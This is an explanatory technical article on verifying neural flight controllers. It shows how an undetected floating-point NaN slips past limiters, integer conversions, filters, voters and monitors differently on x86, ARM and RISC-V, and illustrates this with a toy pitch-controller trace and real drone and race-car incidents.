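# Formal verification of neural controllers in aircraft and spacecraft, and the danger of an undetected NaN

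## Neural controllers, floating-point numbers and NaN

A neural controller is a neural network that turns measurements into commands for an aircraft's control surfaces or engines, or for a spacecraft's thrusters or reaction wheels. Formal verification means proving mathematically that the controller meets a stated property, such as keeping every command within limits, for every allowed input. Most of these proofs treat the network as a function on the real numbers, but the flight computer evaluates it in floating-point arithmetic, which approximates the real numbers and adds a few special values. One of these is NaN ("not a number"), which represents an undefined result such as 0/0. A NaN usually spreads to every later result that depends on it. An ordinary limit check can let it through because NaN is neither larger nor smaller than any number.

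Some neural controllers are fixed networks, meaning that engineers train them and freeze their weights before flight. Others are adaptive controllers, which keep changing their parameters in flight. Both kinds run in the same sort of control loop and use floating-point arithmetic.

### The control loop

A flight control computer repeats one cycle, typically tens of times a second. It reads sensors, such as gyroscopes and air-data probes on an aircraft or a star tracker on a spacecraft. It combines the new readings with its previous estimate of the vehicle's state (attitude, rotation rates, speed and so on) to get an updated estimate. It then computes a command, such as an elevator angle or a wheel torque, from the difference between the estimated state and the desired one, and sends the command to an actuator. The controller and vehicle form a closed loop, in which each command changes the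 next measurement, so an error in one cycle becomes part of the input to later cycles.

*Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard mathematical description. The state of the vehicle at time t is s(t), the command in force is u(t), and the period of the controller is T. At time jT the controller samples the state, s_j = s(jT). It has until the end of the period to compute the next command, u_{j+1}, which the actuator then holds constant for one full period. Meanwhile the vehicle moves continuously, according to a differential equation s'(t) = f(t, s(t), u(t)). A bad command therefore stays in force for at least T seconds.

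A network can sit at several points in this cycle. It can estimate the state from camera images, replace the control law, add a correction to a conventional control law's output, or choose manoeuvres at a higher level and leave the control surfaces to an ordinary autopilot. Clavière and colleagues work through an example of the last kind, ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Once a second, it picks one of five turn rates, from 3 degrees per second left to 3 degrees per second right. Its original design looks up the advice in tables that fill more than 2 gigabytes, too much for older avionics. A set of 45 small networks approximates the tables in about 3 megabytes.

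### One layer of a network

A network is a chain of layers, each of which takes a list of numbers x and produces another list. Most layers do two things. First comes a weighted sum,

z = Wx + b,

where W is a matrix of weights and b a list of constants, the biases. Then comes an activation, a simple function applied to each entry of z separately. The most common is ReLU, which replaces negative entries by zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Another is the hyperbolic tangent, which squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1. The output of one layer is the input of the next, and the last layer delivers the command.

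Training adjusts W and b until the outputs match a large set of examples closely enough. Once W and b are fixed, running a ReLU network takes only multiplications, additions and comparisons with zero. An undefined result can still arise without divisions or square roots, because of the way computers store large numbers.

### Floating-point numbers

Nearly all processors follow IEEE 754, the floating-point standard of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, of which IEEE (2019) is the current edition. Its 32-bit format, binary32, is the usual choice for neural networks. A binary32 number has one sign bit S, eight exponent bits that hold an integer E from 0 to 255, and 23 fraction bits that hold an integer T. For E from 1 to 254 the value is

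(−1)^S × 2^(E−127) × (1 + T/2^23).

An elevator deflection of −6.5 degrees is −(2^2 × 1.625), so S = 1, E = 129 and T/2^23 = 0.625. The two remaining exponents have special meanings. E = 0 covers zero and numbers extremely close to zero. E = 255 means plus or minus infinity if T is zero, and NaN if T is anything else. Almost 17 million of the 4.3 billion possible bit patterns are therefore NaNs.

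The largest finite binary32 number is about 3.4 × 10^38. When a result is too large for the format, the operation overflows and, under the default rounding mode, returns positive or negative infinity. Dividing a non-zero number by zero also gives infinity. The 16-bit format, binary16, saves memory and power on small processors, but its largest finite number is only 65,504.

Infinity on its own is fairly well behaved. It follows the limits that a mathematician would expect: infinity plus 3 is infinity, and 3 divided by infinity is 0. William Kahan, the Berkeley numerical analyst who led the design of the original standard, defends it on that ground. As Kahan (1997), in *Lecture Notes on the Status of IEEE Standard 754*, explains, an infinite intermediate result often turns quietly into a correct finite answer. Trouble starts where no sensible limit exists. The standard then prescribes NaN,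 and the main cases are:

- 0/0 and infinity divided by infinity
- infinity minus infinity
- 0 times infinity
- the square root of a negative number

Library functions can also produce NaN, for example when taking the logarithm of a negative number or the arcsine of a number above 1. The arcsine error can occur in navigation code, where rounding may push a ratio that should equal 1 slightly above it.

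A weighted sum can produce NaN without large inputs or division. Suppose that a layer computes 300 × 300 − 300 × 300 and stores every intermediate result in binary16. The exact answer is 0. But each product is 90,000, which exceeds the largest finite binary16 value, 65,504, so both products become infinity, and infinity minus infinity is NaN.

### The two NaN rules

Two rules govern what happens next. The first is that arithmetic on a NaN normally gives a NaN. The few exceptions follow Kahan's principle that if a function would return the same result whatever number replaced the NaN, it should return that result. For example, a two-component vector with one infinite component has infinite length whatever the other component is, even NaN. Multiplication by zero is not an exception, because 0 times infinity is undefined, so multiplying a NaN in x by a zero weight in W still gives a NaN.

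The second rule concerns comparisons. An ordinary number is always less than, equal to or greater than another. IEEE adds a fourth relation, "unordered", which holds between NaN and everything, including itself. So if x is NaN, then x < 5, x > 5, x ≤ 5, x ≥ 5 and x = 5 are all false, and only x ≠ 5 is true. It is therefore easy to miss when reading code that "not (x < 5)" and "x ≥ 5", which are equivalent for ordinary numbers, differ when x is NaN, because the first is true and the second is false.

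An example from the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University combines the two rules. A program keeps an account balance and refuses any deposit greater than or equal to the maximum minus the current balance. A user types "nan", which the standard C input function accepts as a number. The comparison is false, so the program accepts the deposit and adds NaN to the balance. The balance becomes NaN, and so does everything the program later computes from it.

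Neither of the two rules clearly covers ReLU, so what a ReLU layer does with a NaN depends on how the programmer wrote it. ReLU takes the maximum of its input and zero, and Kahan observed that hardly any implementation of max gave the same answer for (x, y) and (y, x) when x was NaN. He thought max(NaN, 5) should return 5, but admitted that many would disagree.

### Why the standard works this way

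NaN lets a program continue after an undefined operation. Seymour Cray built "Indefinites" into the CDC 6600 computer in 1963, and the manufacturer DEC had "Reserved Operands", but both trapped, meaning that they interrupted the program as soon as it touched one. According to Kahan, this is why nobody used them. The rules for NaN date from 1977 and the design of Intel's 8087 arithmetic chip. They were meant to let a program continue along its normal path until it had more evidence for judging the odd event. The standard example is a program that searches for the root of an equation. It may guess a value outside the range where the equation makes sense, get NaN, and go back to a better guess, whereas a trap would have ended the search.

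Under the standard, an operation that creates a NaN from ordinary operands also raises a status flag, which stays raised until the program clears it. The program can therefore detect the problem later, but only if it checks the flag. Kahan wrote of this scheme, "Deferred judgments are usually better judgments but not always, alas." Programming languages have supported the flags poorly, and Kahan complained of compilers that replaced the test "x equals x", the simplest way to spot a NaN, with the constant "true". Trapping is not clearly better in a flight computer, because a program that stops leaves the actuators without a new command.

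### Testing and proof

Testing means running the controller on chosen inputs and checking its outputs. An engineer can try all 4.3 billion inputs to a function of a single binary32 number. Two such inputs give about 1.8 × 10^19 combinations, which would take more than 500 years to test at a billion per second. A flight controller has more than two inputs, and it also has memory, so the same readings can lead to different commands. A directed search for failures, known as falsification, makes better use of the time, but Clavière and colleagues point out that it can only show that a system is unsafe, never that it is safe.

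Formal verification covers all the inputs at once. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, write the usual form of the property as

if x is in D_in, then f(x) is in D_out,

where f is the network, D_in the input domain (the set of inputs for which the proof holds) and D_out the set of acceptable outputs. An analysis is sound if it never declares a property true when it is false. It is complete if it also never rejects a property that is true. For safety, soundness is the one that cannot be given up. Many practical methods sacrifice completeness for speed, because exact verification of common networks is NP-complete, which in practice means that the worst cases become hopeless as networks grow.

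A sound analysis can be imprecise. For example, if x lies between 0 and 1, an analysis that bounds each term separately will conclude that x − x lies between −1 and 1. These bounds are sound because they contain the true value, 0, but an engineer who needed the result to stay below 0.5 would get a false alarm.

Soundness is always relative to a model, and a model that uses real numbers differs from floating-point arithmetic. Manino and colleagues illustrate the difference with SoftSign, an activation function given by x/(|x| + 1). Over the real numbers, it never decreases as x grows. In binary32, it decreases from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.0000029. This error is tiny, but they note that such discrepancies are large enough to invalidate many existing safety proofs for neural networks. NaN is a worse mismatch than rounding because it does not exist in the real-number model,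 so even a sound proof in that model cannot rule it out. SoftSign produces NaN at x = infinity, where the formula becomes infinity divided by infinity, although the true limit is 1.

An engineer usually describes the input domain, D_in, by a lower and an upper limit on each measurement. A NaN satisfies neither limit, so it lies outside the domain and the proof does not apply to it. The SoftSign test program in the study by Manino and colleagues explicitly excludes NaN and infinity before it checks anything else.

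### Failure conditions and assurance levels

How strong the evidence must be depends on what happens if the controller fails. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets the rules for large transport aeroplanes. Its regulation *System Safety Assessments* (2024) covers flight controls among other systems, and *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives the accompanying guidance. Both use the idea of a failure condition, which is the effect of one or more failures or errors on the aircraft and the people in or around it. Failure conditions have five grades, and each grade corresponds to one level on a separate scale of assurance levels, from A to E, which sets how rigorously the software must be developed.

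| Failure condition | Typical effect | Average probability per flight hour | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | about 10^-9 or less | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; serious or fatal injury to a few people | about 10^-7 or less | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin; possible injuries | about 10^-5 or less | C |
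| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin; some discomfort | about 10^-3 or less | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | no requirement | E |

The often misread limit of 10^-9, or one in a billion flight hours, applies to each catastrophic failure condition separately, as an average over the whole life of all aircraft of a type. It dates back to Concorde. British regulators in the 1960s put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, which left 10^-7 per hour for all systems together. They then assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred possible catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of 10^-9. The FAA does not treat the limit as a target for the accident rate. Meeting it does not excuse a design in which a single failure is catastrophic, and under the FAA's definition a set of failures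 with a common cause counts as a single failure. If three computers ran the same network on the same input and all produced NaN, that would count as one failure.

The number also suits hardware failures better than software mistakes. Engineers can measure and combine the rates at which pumps and circuit boards fail. A software mistake has no such rate, because the same input in the same state produces the same fault every time. A direct test would need a billion flight hours, about 114,000 years for one aircraft, which is impractical. The FAA therefore classes design mistakes as errors, which may cause failures but are not failures themselves. For complex systems that nobody can test exhaustively, it accepts development assurance, a planned process for finding and correcting errors, whose rigour matches the severity of the possible effects.

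For software, that process is the one in DO-178C, an industry document that the FAA recognises. Under the FAA's *AC 20-115D* (2017), applicants should satisfy every objective for their assurance level. The International Federation of Airworthiness lists flight controls and autopilots as typical level A systems, brakes as level B and flight management systems as level C. A neural controller with full authority over the control surfaces would ordinarily belong in level A, where the process depends on developers being able to specify in advance what the software must do. Clavière and colleagues see this as the main obstacle, because the specification of a trained network is usually its set of examples, which fixes the right output at those points and leaves it open everywhere else.

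## How an undetected NaN reaches the controls

Suppose a controller for an elevator that travels from −25 to 25 degrees finishes a cycle with its command u equal to NaN. A sensor driver may have delivered NaN instead of a pitch reading, or a weighted sum may have subtracted infinity from infinity. The command still has to pass through several pieces of ordinary code before it reaches the elevator. All of them work correctly for finite numbers, but their handling of NaN depends on details that programmers rarely think about, such as the order of two arguments or the make of the processor.

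### Limiters made of comparisons

Many limiters look like this:

```c
if (u > 25.0f)
    u = 25.0f;
else if (u < -25.0f)
    u = -25.0f;
```

If u is NaN, both comparisons are false, so neither assignment runs and u stays NaN. The code only replaces values that are too large or too small, so it doesn't guarantee that u ends up in range, though readers tend to assume it does.

Other ways of writing the same limit give other results. Monniaux (2008), in *The pitfalls of verifying floating-point computations*, compares four C expressions for the minimum of x and y. Each has the form "test ? a : b", which yields a if the test is true and b if it is false. The four are equivalent for real numbers, but not when x is NaN and y is 1:

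| Expression | Result |
|---|---|
| x < y ? x : y | 1 |
| x <= y ? x : y | 1 |
| x > y ? y : x | NaN |
| x >= y ? y : x | NaN |

When the test is false, the expression returns whichever variable the programmer wrote last, but a compiler can change this. With the option -ffast-math, GCC, a common C compiler, may assume that NaN never occurs. Monniaux found that GCC with this option compiled all four expressions as if they were the first, which needs only one x86 instruction. Intel's compiler did so by default. An upper limit in the third form, with u for x and 25 for y, returns NaN as written when u is NaN, but returns 25 after this optimisation.

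### Limiters made of fmin and fmax

C also has library functions for the smaller and larger of two numbers, and they make a shorter limiter:

```c
u = fminf(fmaxf(u, -25.0f), 25.0f);
```

Clamping the command u with fminf(fmaxf(u, −25), 25) turns a NaN into −25. The C functions treat NaN as missing data and return the other argument, so fmaxf(NaN, −25) returns −25, and fminf leaves it unchanged. The result is a hard-over, in which the actuator is driven to the end of its travel. Because −25 is a legal command, a later range check cannot distinguish it from a deliberate one. Nesting the calls the other way round, as fmaxf(fminf(u, 25), −25), gives the same result for every ordinary number but turns a NaN into 25.

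The 2008 edition of IEEE 754 was the first to define minimum and maximum operations, called minNum and maxNum. *The Removal/Demotion of MinNum and MaxNum Operations from IEEE 754™-2018* (Chen, 2017) explains why the standard's working group gave them up. If one operand is a quiet NaN, the kind that arithmetic produces, both operations return the other operand. If one is a signalling NaN, they return a quiet NaN. A signalling NaN differs from a quiet one in one bit and raises the invalid-operation flag when an operation uses it. Arithmetic never creates a signalling NaN, but raw bits copied from memory or a data bus can form one.

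The result then depends on the order of the operations. If S is a signalling NaN, minNum(1, minNum(1, S)) is 1, while minNum(minNum(1, 1), S) is NaN. Chen also describes an ARM instruction that finds the maximum of a list by working in pairs, and returns 2 for the list 1, 2, 3, S.

The 2019 edition offers two replacement pairs. Its minimum and maximum return NaN if either operand is NaN, a change that Demmel, Dongarra and colleagues (2022), in *Proposed Consistent Exception Handling for the BLAS and LAPACK*, describe as a bug fix. Its minimumNumber and maximumNumber return NaN only if both operands are NaN. The C FP group's *Min-max functions* (2020), a proposal for the C standard, points out that none of the new operations is equivalent to an old one, and that C's fmin and fmax correspond to the old ones. For the limiter above, the choice of operations has these effects:

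| Operations | Edition | Output for a quiet NaN | Output for a signalling NaN |
|---|---|---|---|
| minNum, maxNum | 2008 | −25 | 25 |
| minimum, maximum | 2019 | NaN | NaN |
| minimumNumber, maximumNumber | 2019 | −25 | −25 |

Which of the 2019 pairs is safer depends on the program. The first preserves the NaN, which is helpful if a later check looks for it and harmful otherwise. The second always returns a number in range but removes any sign that a NaN occurred. According to Chen, the working group saw the same conflict in existing uses, where a NaN was sometimes the most interesting entry in a list and sometimes the least interesting.

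Processors also handle NaNs differently. RISC-V's *"F" Extension for Single-Precision Floating-Point, Version 2.2*, part of the manual for an open processor design, specifies the minimumNumber behaviour. Microchip's *Minimum and Maximum Functions* describes an embedded chip with separate instructions for both 2019 pairs. According to *A consistent set of semantics for the floating-point minimum and maximum operations*, from the developers of LLVM, a framework behind many compilers, LLVM's oldest pair does not follow its own documentation on every processor. What the one-line limiter does with a NaN therefore depends on both the compiler and the processor.

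### Conversion to an integer

Many actuators take whole numbers. If the NaN has come through the comparison limiter, the next lines might be:

```c
int32_t counts = (int32_t)(1000.0f * u);  /* thousandths of a degree */
if (counts > 25000)  counts = 25000;
if (counts < -25000) counts = -25000;
```

An integer variable cannot hold NaN. SEI's *FLP34-C. Ensure that floating-point conversions are within range of the new type* classes converting NaN to an integer as undefined behaviour, so the C standard places no requirement on what the program does next. For compilers that declare support for IEEE arithmetic, an annex to the standard specifies, under *Floating to integer conversion*, that the operation raises the invalid-operation flag and returns an unspecified value. IEEE 754 does not specify the value either, according to Libre-SOC's *Floating-point to Integer Conversion Overview*, so the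 designers of each processor chose their own.

On x86, the answer is the most negative integer, according to the Intel manual that Crusoe (2023), in *Floating point to integer conversion functions incorrect results w/ NaN constants*, cites. ARM processors return zero, a rule that Maydell, in *ARM: Return correct result for float-to-integer conversion of NaN*, added to a software emulator that had got it wrong. The RISC-V manual prescribes the largest positive integer. With the three lines of code above, the elevator goes to three different places:

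| Processor | Converted NaN | After the integer limiter | Elevator |
|---|---|---|---|
| x86 | −2,147,483,648 | −25,000 | −25° |
| ARM | 0 | 0 | 0° |
| RISC-V | 2,147,483,647 | 25,000 | 25° |

The integer limiter works correctly, but it can only bring a meaningless number within the allowed range. If the program instead keeps only the lowest 16 bits of the converted value, because the actuator has a 16-bit input, x86 and ARM both give 0 and RISC-V gives −1, so the elevator stays practically neutral on all three.

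Go has the same problem. In *builtin: result of casting float64 NaN to int64 varies depending on GOARCH*, funa12 (2024) reported that a one-line program converting NaN to an integer printed 0 on ARM and −9,223,372,036,854,775,808 on x86. A Go developer replied that the language allows this. In another report to the Go project, *cmd/compile: uint32(math.NaN()) returns -1 on riscv64*, converting NaN to an unsigned 32-bit integer gave all ones on RISC-V and zero on every other processor.

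*The overflow when converting from float to integer is undefined behavior* (2013), from the project behind Frama-C, a tool for analysing C programs, shows that converting the same oversized number twice can produce two different integers, even on a single processor. The Clang compiler calculated one result in advance as 2,147,483,647 and left the other to the x86 conversion instruction, which gives −2,147,483,648. GCC had a related bug, the subject of Crusoe's comment, in which optimisation produced wrong results for constant NaNs. A test that converts a constant NaN may therefore test only the compiler and never run the processor's conversion instruction.

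Java and Rust avoid the uncertainty by always converting NaN to the integer 0. *Update the runtime to have deterministic floating-point to integer conversions* proposes the same for Microsoft's .NET, after differences between processors had led to bugs that were hard to diagnose. It estimates that a simple conversion on one Intel processor would take 19 to 24 clock cycles instead of about 7. A fixed result makes tests repeatable, but 0 is still a valid elevator command. Arm's *Overflow in floating-point to integer conversion*, a tutorial on moving code between processors, gives an example that also substitutes 0 but first tests for NaN and prints a message. A flight program that substituted 0 without reporting the NaN would hide the fault.

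### Integrators and filters

One bad command would matter less if every cycle started afresh, but most controllers carry some memory from one cycle to the next. An integrator, for example, adds up the error over time so that the controller can remove a small but persistent offset:

```c
integral = integral + 0.1f * error;
```

If error is NaN even once, the integral becomes NaN and stays NaN, because adding any number to NaN gives NaN. The account balance in the SEI example fails the same way. Programmers usually limit an integral to stop it from growing too large. If they write the limit with comparisons, the integral stays NaN. With fminf and fmaxf, it jumps to one end of its allowed range, which is wrong but finite, and later values of error can bring it back toward the correct value.

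Smoothing filters have the same weakness. A common one computes y = 0.9y + 0.1x each cycle, where x is the latest reading. The effect of a finite glitch in x shrinks by a tenth per cycle, so less than 1% of it remains after 44 cycles, but a single NaN in x makes y NaN in every later cycle because 0.9 times NaN is NaN. A moving average recovers if the program sums all its stored readings again each cycle, because the NaN eventually drops out of the window. If the program instead keeps a running total, adding the newest reading and subtracting the oldest, the total stays NaN.

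A Kalman filter, the usual way to estimate a vehicle's state from several sensors, spreads the damage as well as preserving it. It predicts the state x and then corrects the prediction with the measurements z:

x_new = x + K(z − Hx).

Here H converts a state into the measurements it should produce, and K is a matrix of gains. A NaN in one measurement makes one entry of z − Hx NaN. The update to every state variable includes that entry multiplied by a gain, and the product is NaN even if the gain is zero. A fault in an altimeter can therefore turn the estimates of attitude and speed into NaN.

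Filters often test a measurement before using it. If r is one entry of z − Hx and s is its expected variance, this line rejects anything more than three standard deviations from the prediction:

```c
if (r * r / s > 9.0f) reject = 1;
```

A NaN passes a check that rejects the measurement if r * r / s is greater than 9, because that comparison is false for a NaN. A check that accepted the measurement only if r * r / s was at most 9 would have stopped it, although the two checks give the same result for ordinary numbers.

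Matrix software can spread a NaN too far or hide it. *NaN-Propagation* (2025) describes a method that feeds NaNs into a program to trace which outputs depend on which inputs. It reports that some older libraries return a whole vector of NaNs where only one entry should be NaN, and that programs that overwrite NaNs hide the dependence. Demmel and colleagues found that SGESV, a routine in the standard linear algebra library LAPACK that solves systems of equations in binary32, can fail to pass a NaN or infinity on to its result. A filter that relied on such a routine could continue with a finite but wrong estimate.

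Only a reset clears a NaN from an integrator or filter of this kind, and the program does not trigger a reset until a check detects the fault.

### Voters and monitors

Aircraft with critical flight controls usually have several flight computers, which compare their results. If a and b are the commands from two of them, a typical test for disagreement is:

```c
if (fabsf(a - b) > limit) disagree = 1;
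```

If a is NaN, then a − b and its absolute value are also NaN. The comparison is therefore false, and the program reports no disagreement, whatever the value of b.

With three computers, a program can pick the middle command:

```c
if ((a <= b && b <= c) || (c <= b && b <= a)) return b;
if ((b <= a && a <= c) || (c <= a && a <= b)) return a;
return c;
```

If any of the three commands is NaN, all the tests fail and the code returns c. That is a healthy command when a or b is NaN, but when c is NaN, the code has picked the one faulty computer out of three. A test campaign that injected the fault only into the first computer would miss this. The same voter built from fminf and fmaxf, as max(min(a, b), min(max(a, b), c)), returns a healthy command whichever of the three is NaN. These functions drop a NaN and return their other argument, which is useful here because that argument comes from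 the other computers' commands, whereas in the limiter it is an end stop.

Redundancy helps less if the same NaN reaches every computer. Suppose all three computers receive it from a shared sensor and vote after converting it to an integer. Three x86 processors agree on −25 degrees. One x86, one ARM and one RISC-V processor produce −25, 0 and 25, so the disagreement test detects the fault and the middle command is 0. Some designers use different processors in redundant computers to avoid common faults, and here that choice would give some protection because the processors convert NaN differently.

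A run-time monitor is simple code that checks the controller during flight and can hand control to a backup controller. It may watch the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, because too large an angle causes a stall:

```c
float margin = max_alpha - alpha;   /* degrees left before the limit */
if (margin < 0.0f) use_backup();
```

If alpha is NaN, margin is NaN and the main controller stays active. A watchdog timer, which restarts a computer that has stopped responding, does not help either, because the program keeps running on schedule.

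The limiter, the voter and the monitor share a weakness against a NaN because each acts only when a comparison is true. A safety analysis might still count them as independent protections.

On RISC-V, a less-than comparison with a NaN returns false and sets the invalid-operation flag. But RISC-V has no traps for floating-point exceptions, so the program has to read the flag to detect the problem. The flags also don't record every operation on a NaN. Demmel and colleagues note that adding 3 to an existing quiet NaN gives NaN without raising any flag. They chose not to depend on the flags, partly because accelerators such as graphics processors may not provide them.

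### ReLU layers that hide a NaN

So far the NaN has appeared in the command itself. It can also enter at the network's input and disappear before the output. Here are three ways to write ReLU:

```c
y = x > 0.0f ? x : 0.0f;   /* NaN becomes 0    */
y = fmaxf(x, 0.0f);        /* NaN becomes 0    */
y = x < 0.0f ? 0.0f : x;   /* NaN stays NaN    */
```

Consider a network with two inputs, the pitch error e and the pitch rate q, and two hidden neurons:

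h1 = ReLU(0.8e − 0.5q)
h2 = ReLU(0.5q − 0.8e)
u = 2h1 − 2h2 + 0.5

If q is NaN, both weighted sums are NaN. Either of the first two versions of ReLU then sets h1 and h2 to 0, so u is 0.5. The network gives the same command when e and q are both zero, meaning the aircraft is exactly on target and not rotating. The pitch error no longer affects the command, even though its sensor works.

In any network whose first layer connects every input to every neuron, one NaN input makes the whole first layer NaN. A ReLU written in the usual way turns those NaNs into zeros, and the later layers compute a constant from their biases. Checking the output for NaN then finds nothing. A range check also misses the fault if the constant is within limits, and a rate-of-change check misses it if the constant is close to the previous command. According to *NaN-Propagation*, code that overwrites NaNs is rare in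 engineering analysis, but it is routine in neural networks because the usual ReLU does this at every hidden neuron.

Special-purpose chips can hide a NaN even when the programmer's code does not. *Apple Neural Engine* (2026) tested the neural network accelerator in Apple's processors and found that it converts every incoming NaN to positive infinity. The hyperbolic tangent of a NaN then comes out as 1.0, and the chip never returns a NaN to later code. A controller that multiplied that 1.0 by 25 to get an elevator angle would command a hard-over. Apple's chip is not flight hardware, but its behaviour shows that engineers cannot assume an accelerator follows IEEE rules without testing it or reading its specification closely.

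### Ten cycles of a small controller

The following controller tries to hold a pitch angle of 5 degrees. It runs once every 0.1 seconds, and its network has two ReLU neurons, which together compute 2e:

```c
e = 5.0f - pitch;
integral = integral + 0.1f * e;
u = 2.0f * relu(e) - 2.0f * relu(-e) + integral;
```

The comparison limiter and the integer conversion from above follow these lines. In the equally simple aircraft model, the pitch rate in degrees per second equals the elevator angle in degrees. In cycle 1 the pitch is 0, so e is 5, the integral becomes 0.5 and u is 10.5. The pitch therefore rises by 1.05 degrees before cycle 2.

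The pitch sensor returns NaN only in cycle 4. The table gives the true pitch at the start of each cycle. The columns for the integral and u apply to the x86, ARM and RISC-V versions. The last column, "masked", is for a variant in which ReLU turns NaN into 0 and `fminf(fmaxf(integral, -10), 10)` limits the integral to between −10 and 10.

| Cycle | Pitch, no fault | Integral | u | Pitch, x86 | Pitch, ARM | Pitch, RISC-V | Pitch, masked |
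|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 10.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 1.05 | 0.90 | 8.80 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 1.93 | 1.20 | 7.34 | 1.93 | 1.93 | 1.93 | 1.93 |
| 4 | 2.66 | NaN | NaN | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 |
| 5 | 3.27 | NaN | NaN | 0.16 | 2.66 | 5.16 | 1.66 |
| 6 | 3.78 | NaN | NaN | −2.34 | 2.66 | 7.66 | 1.36 |
| 7 | 4.20 | NaN | NaN | −4.84 | 2.66 | 10.16 | 1.16 |
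| 8 | 4.54 | NaN | NaN | −7.34 | 2.66 | 12.66 | 1.04 |
| 9 | 4.82 | NaN | NaN | −9.84 | 2.66 | 15.16 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 5.04 | NaN | NaN | −12.34 | 2.66 | 17.66 | 0.97 |

The sensor works again from cycle 5, but the integral never recovers. On x86 the elevator stays at −25 degrees, and 0.6 seconds after the fault the nose is more than 12 degrees below the horizon. On RISC-V the nose is almost 18 degrees above it. On ARM the elevator stays neutral, so the toy aircraft holds its pitch, but a real one would drift with the next gust and the controller would not respond.

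A finite error of the same duration has a much milder effect. If the sensor had reported 20 degrees in cycle 4, the elevator would also have gone to −25 degrees, but only for one cycle. The pitch would have dropped to 0.16 degrees and climbed back to 3.72 degrees by cycle 10.

In the masked variant, the network contributes 0 in cycle 4 and the integral jumps to −10, so u is −10. Every number from then on is finite and within its limits, but in cycle 10 the pitch is four degrees too low and takes nearly four more seconds to come within half a degree of the target. An engineer reviewing the flight recording would probably suspect a badly tuned controller.

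### When a NaN is fatal and when it is harmless

The trace shows that a NaN can be fatal but is not always, because one missing reading can leave the elevator neutral or hold it at either stop. The source code does not determine which. Much early testing of flight software happens on x86 desktops. If the flight computer has an ARM processor, a fault that causes an obvious hard-over on the desktop can leave the elevator unresponsive at neutral in flight. Similarly, a test on ARM can miss a hard-over that would occur on RISC-V.

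The danger also depends on how much time is left to respond. At cruising altitude, a crew may be able to disconnect the controller. Just above a runway, or in a rocket during ascent, a second of full deflection can be enough to lose the vehicle. Demmel and colleagues cite an actual crash, in a robotic car race, as a reason for handling exceptions properly. Monniaux reports that designers of most critical embedded systems want to rule out NaNs and infinities, using formal methods among other tools. The alternative he describes is to trap the first invalid operation and then run a simpler version of the program. This helps only if the simpler version does not read the same corrupted state.

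A NaN is harmless if it never influences a command, for example when it only enters a log file, or when a voter built from fminf and fmaxf discards it and uses the values from two healthy computers. It can also be harmless if the actuator's electronics reject invalid messages and hold the last good position for one cycle.

A controller without memory can also recover once the sensor returns valid readings. If the controller in the trace computed only 2e, with no integral, a single NaN on x86 would throw the pitch off by 2.5 degrees. From the next reading on, the controller would remove a fifth of the remaining error in each cycle. It would still hold a hard-over if the sensor kept returning NaN, so this argument also needs a limit on how long the fault can last.

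## What past failures show

The clearest documented case of a NaN reaching an actuator is the crash of a driverless racing car in October 2020. The car, entered by the Schaffhausen Institute of Technology, set off on its run in the Roborace series and drove into a concrete wall during a live stream. Stumpf (2020), in *Here’s Why That Autonomous Race Car Crashed Straight Into a Wall*, based an account on Reddit posts in which one of the team's engineers explained the crash. This is probably the robotic race car crash that Demmel and colleagues cite.

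### The Roborace crash

In Roborace, a human first drives the car from the pit boxes to the start line, on an initialisation lap. On one of these laps, something turned the steering command into NaN, and the steering locked fully to the right. The NaN was still there when the car switched to autonomous mode. The acceleration command was normal, so the car pulled away with its wheels still turned fully to the right.

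The team had written checks for the failures it thought most likely, but the checks covered only valid numbers. The controller ran in MATLAB, an engineering software package in which a NaN does not stop the program. The NaN appeared on the team's telemetry screens among about 1,500 other values, but operators usually looked only at the status flags, which were all green.

The engineer did not explain where the NaN came from or which step turned it into full right lock. A limiter made of fmin and fmax or a conversion to an integer could have done it. These posts are much weaker evidence than a formal investigation, but the engineer worked on the car and had little reason to invent an embarrassing mistake.

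### Drone autopilots

PX4 and ArduPilot are open-source drone autopilots. Their users often post flight logs publicly after a crash, and several of these logs contain NaNs.

A quadcopter running ArduPilot's Copter 3.4.4 flew away because a speed setting for its position-holding mode was zero, a value the navigation code did not guard against. When the pilot switched to that mode, the desired positions in the log became NaN and the drone stopped responding to the sticks. The pilot then commanded it to return home. The desired altitude also became NaN, the throttle went to maximum, and the drone climbed past its 80-metre altitude limit to about 1,700 metres. It crashed a couple of miles away after its batteries ran down. The pilot had tried several other modes, but they all used the same navigation code. Stabilize, a simpler mode that does not use that code, would have restored control.

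A vertical-take-off aircraft running PX4 1.15.2 crashed in a way that closely resembles the integrator example. When its operators switched it from an external program's commands back to its stored mission, it pitched down and dived. In the crash log, the pitch integrator was NaN in the first record after the switch and in almost every later one. It was never NaN in the log of another flight that used the same procedure and went well. The operators did not find what triggered the NaN. They discovered it only after converting the logs to tables, because their plotting tools drew no line for it, which looked the same as a value that had stopped updating.

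Some other fields in those tables were NaN throughout the good flight too. PX4 uses NaN deliberately, to mark a quantity that nobody has commanded. A program that controls only acceleration fills the position and velocity fields with NaN, and the autopilot skips those control loops. A PX4 user who did this reported in *ROS2 Offboard*, a thread on the PX4 forum, that the drone started to descend as if to land. The same firmware had worked perfectly in simulation on a laptop.

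On the drone, a limiter replaced the NaN in the vertical speed field with the downward speed limit of 1 metre per second. The same user, jmltt, reported this in *Platform-Specific PX4 Bug* to the drone's manufacturer, ModalAI, which reproduced it. The source code used comparisons that leave a NaN unchanged, but the compiler for the drone's Hexagon processor had translated the upper limit into a minimum instruction, which returns the other operand if one is NaN. Monniaux had seen GCC make a similar substitution, though only with an option that allows it. In July 2026 ModalAI built a version with an explicit NaN check and submitted the fix to PX4. Nobody reported a crash from this bug, but a proof about the source code would have failed to reveal it, just as the simulation did.

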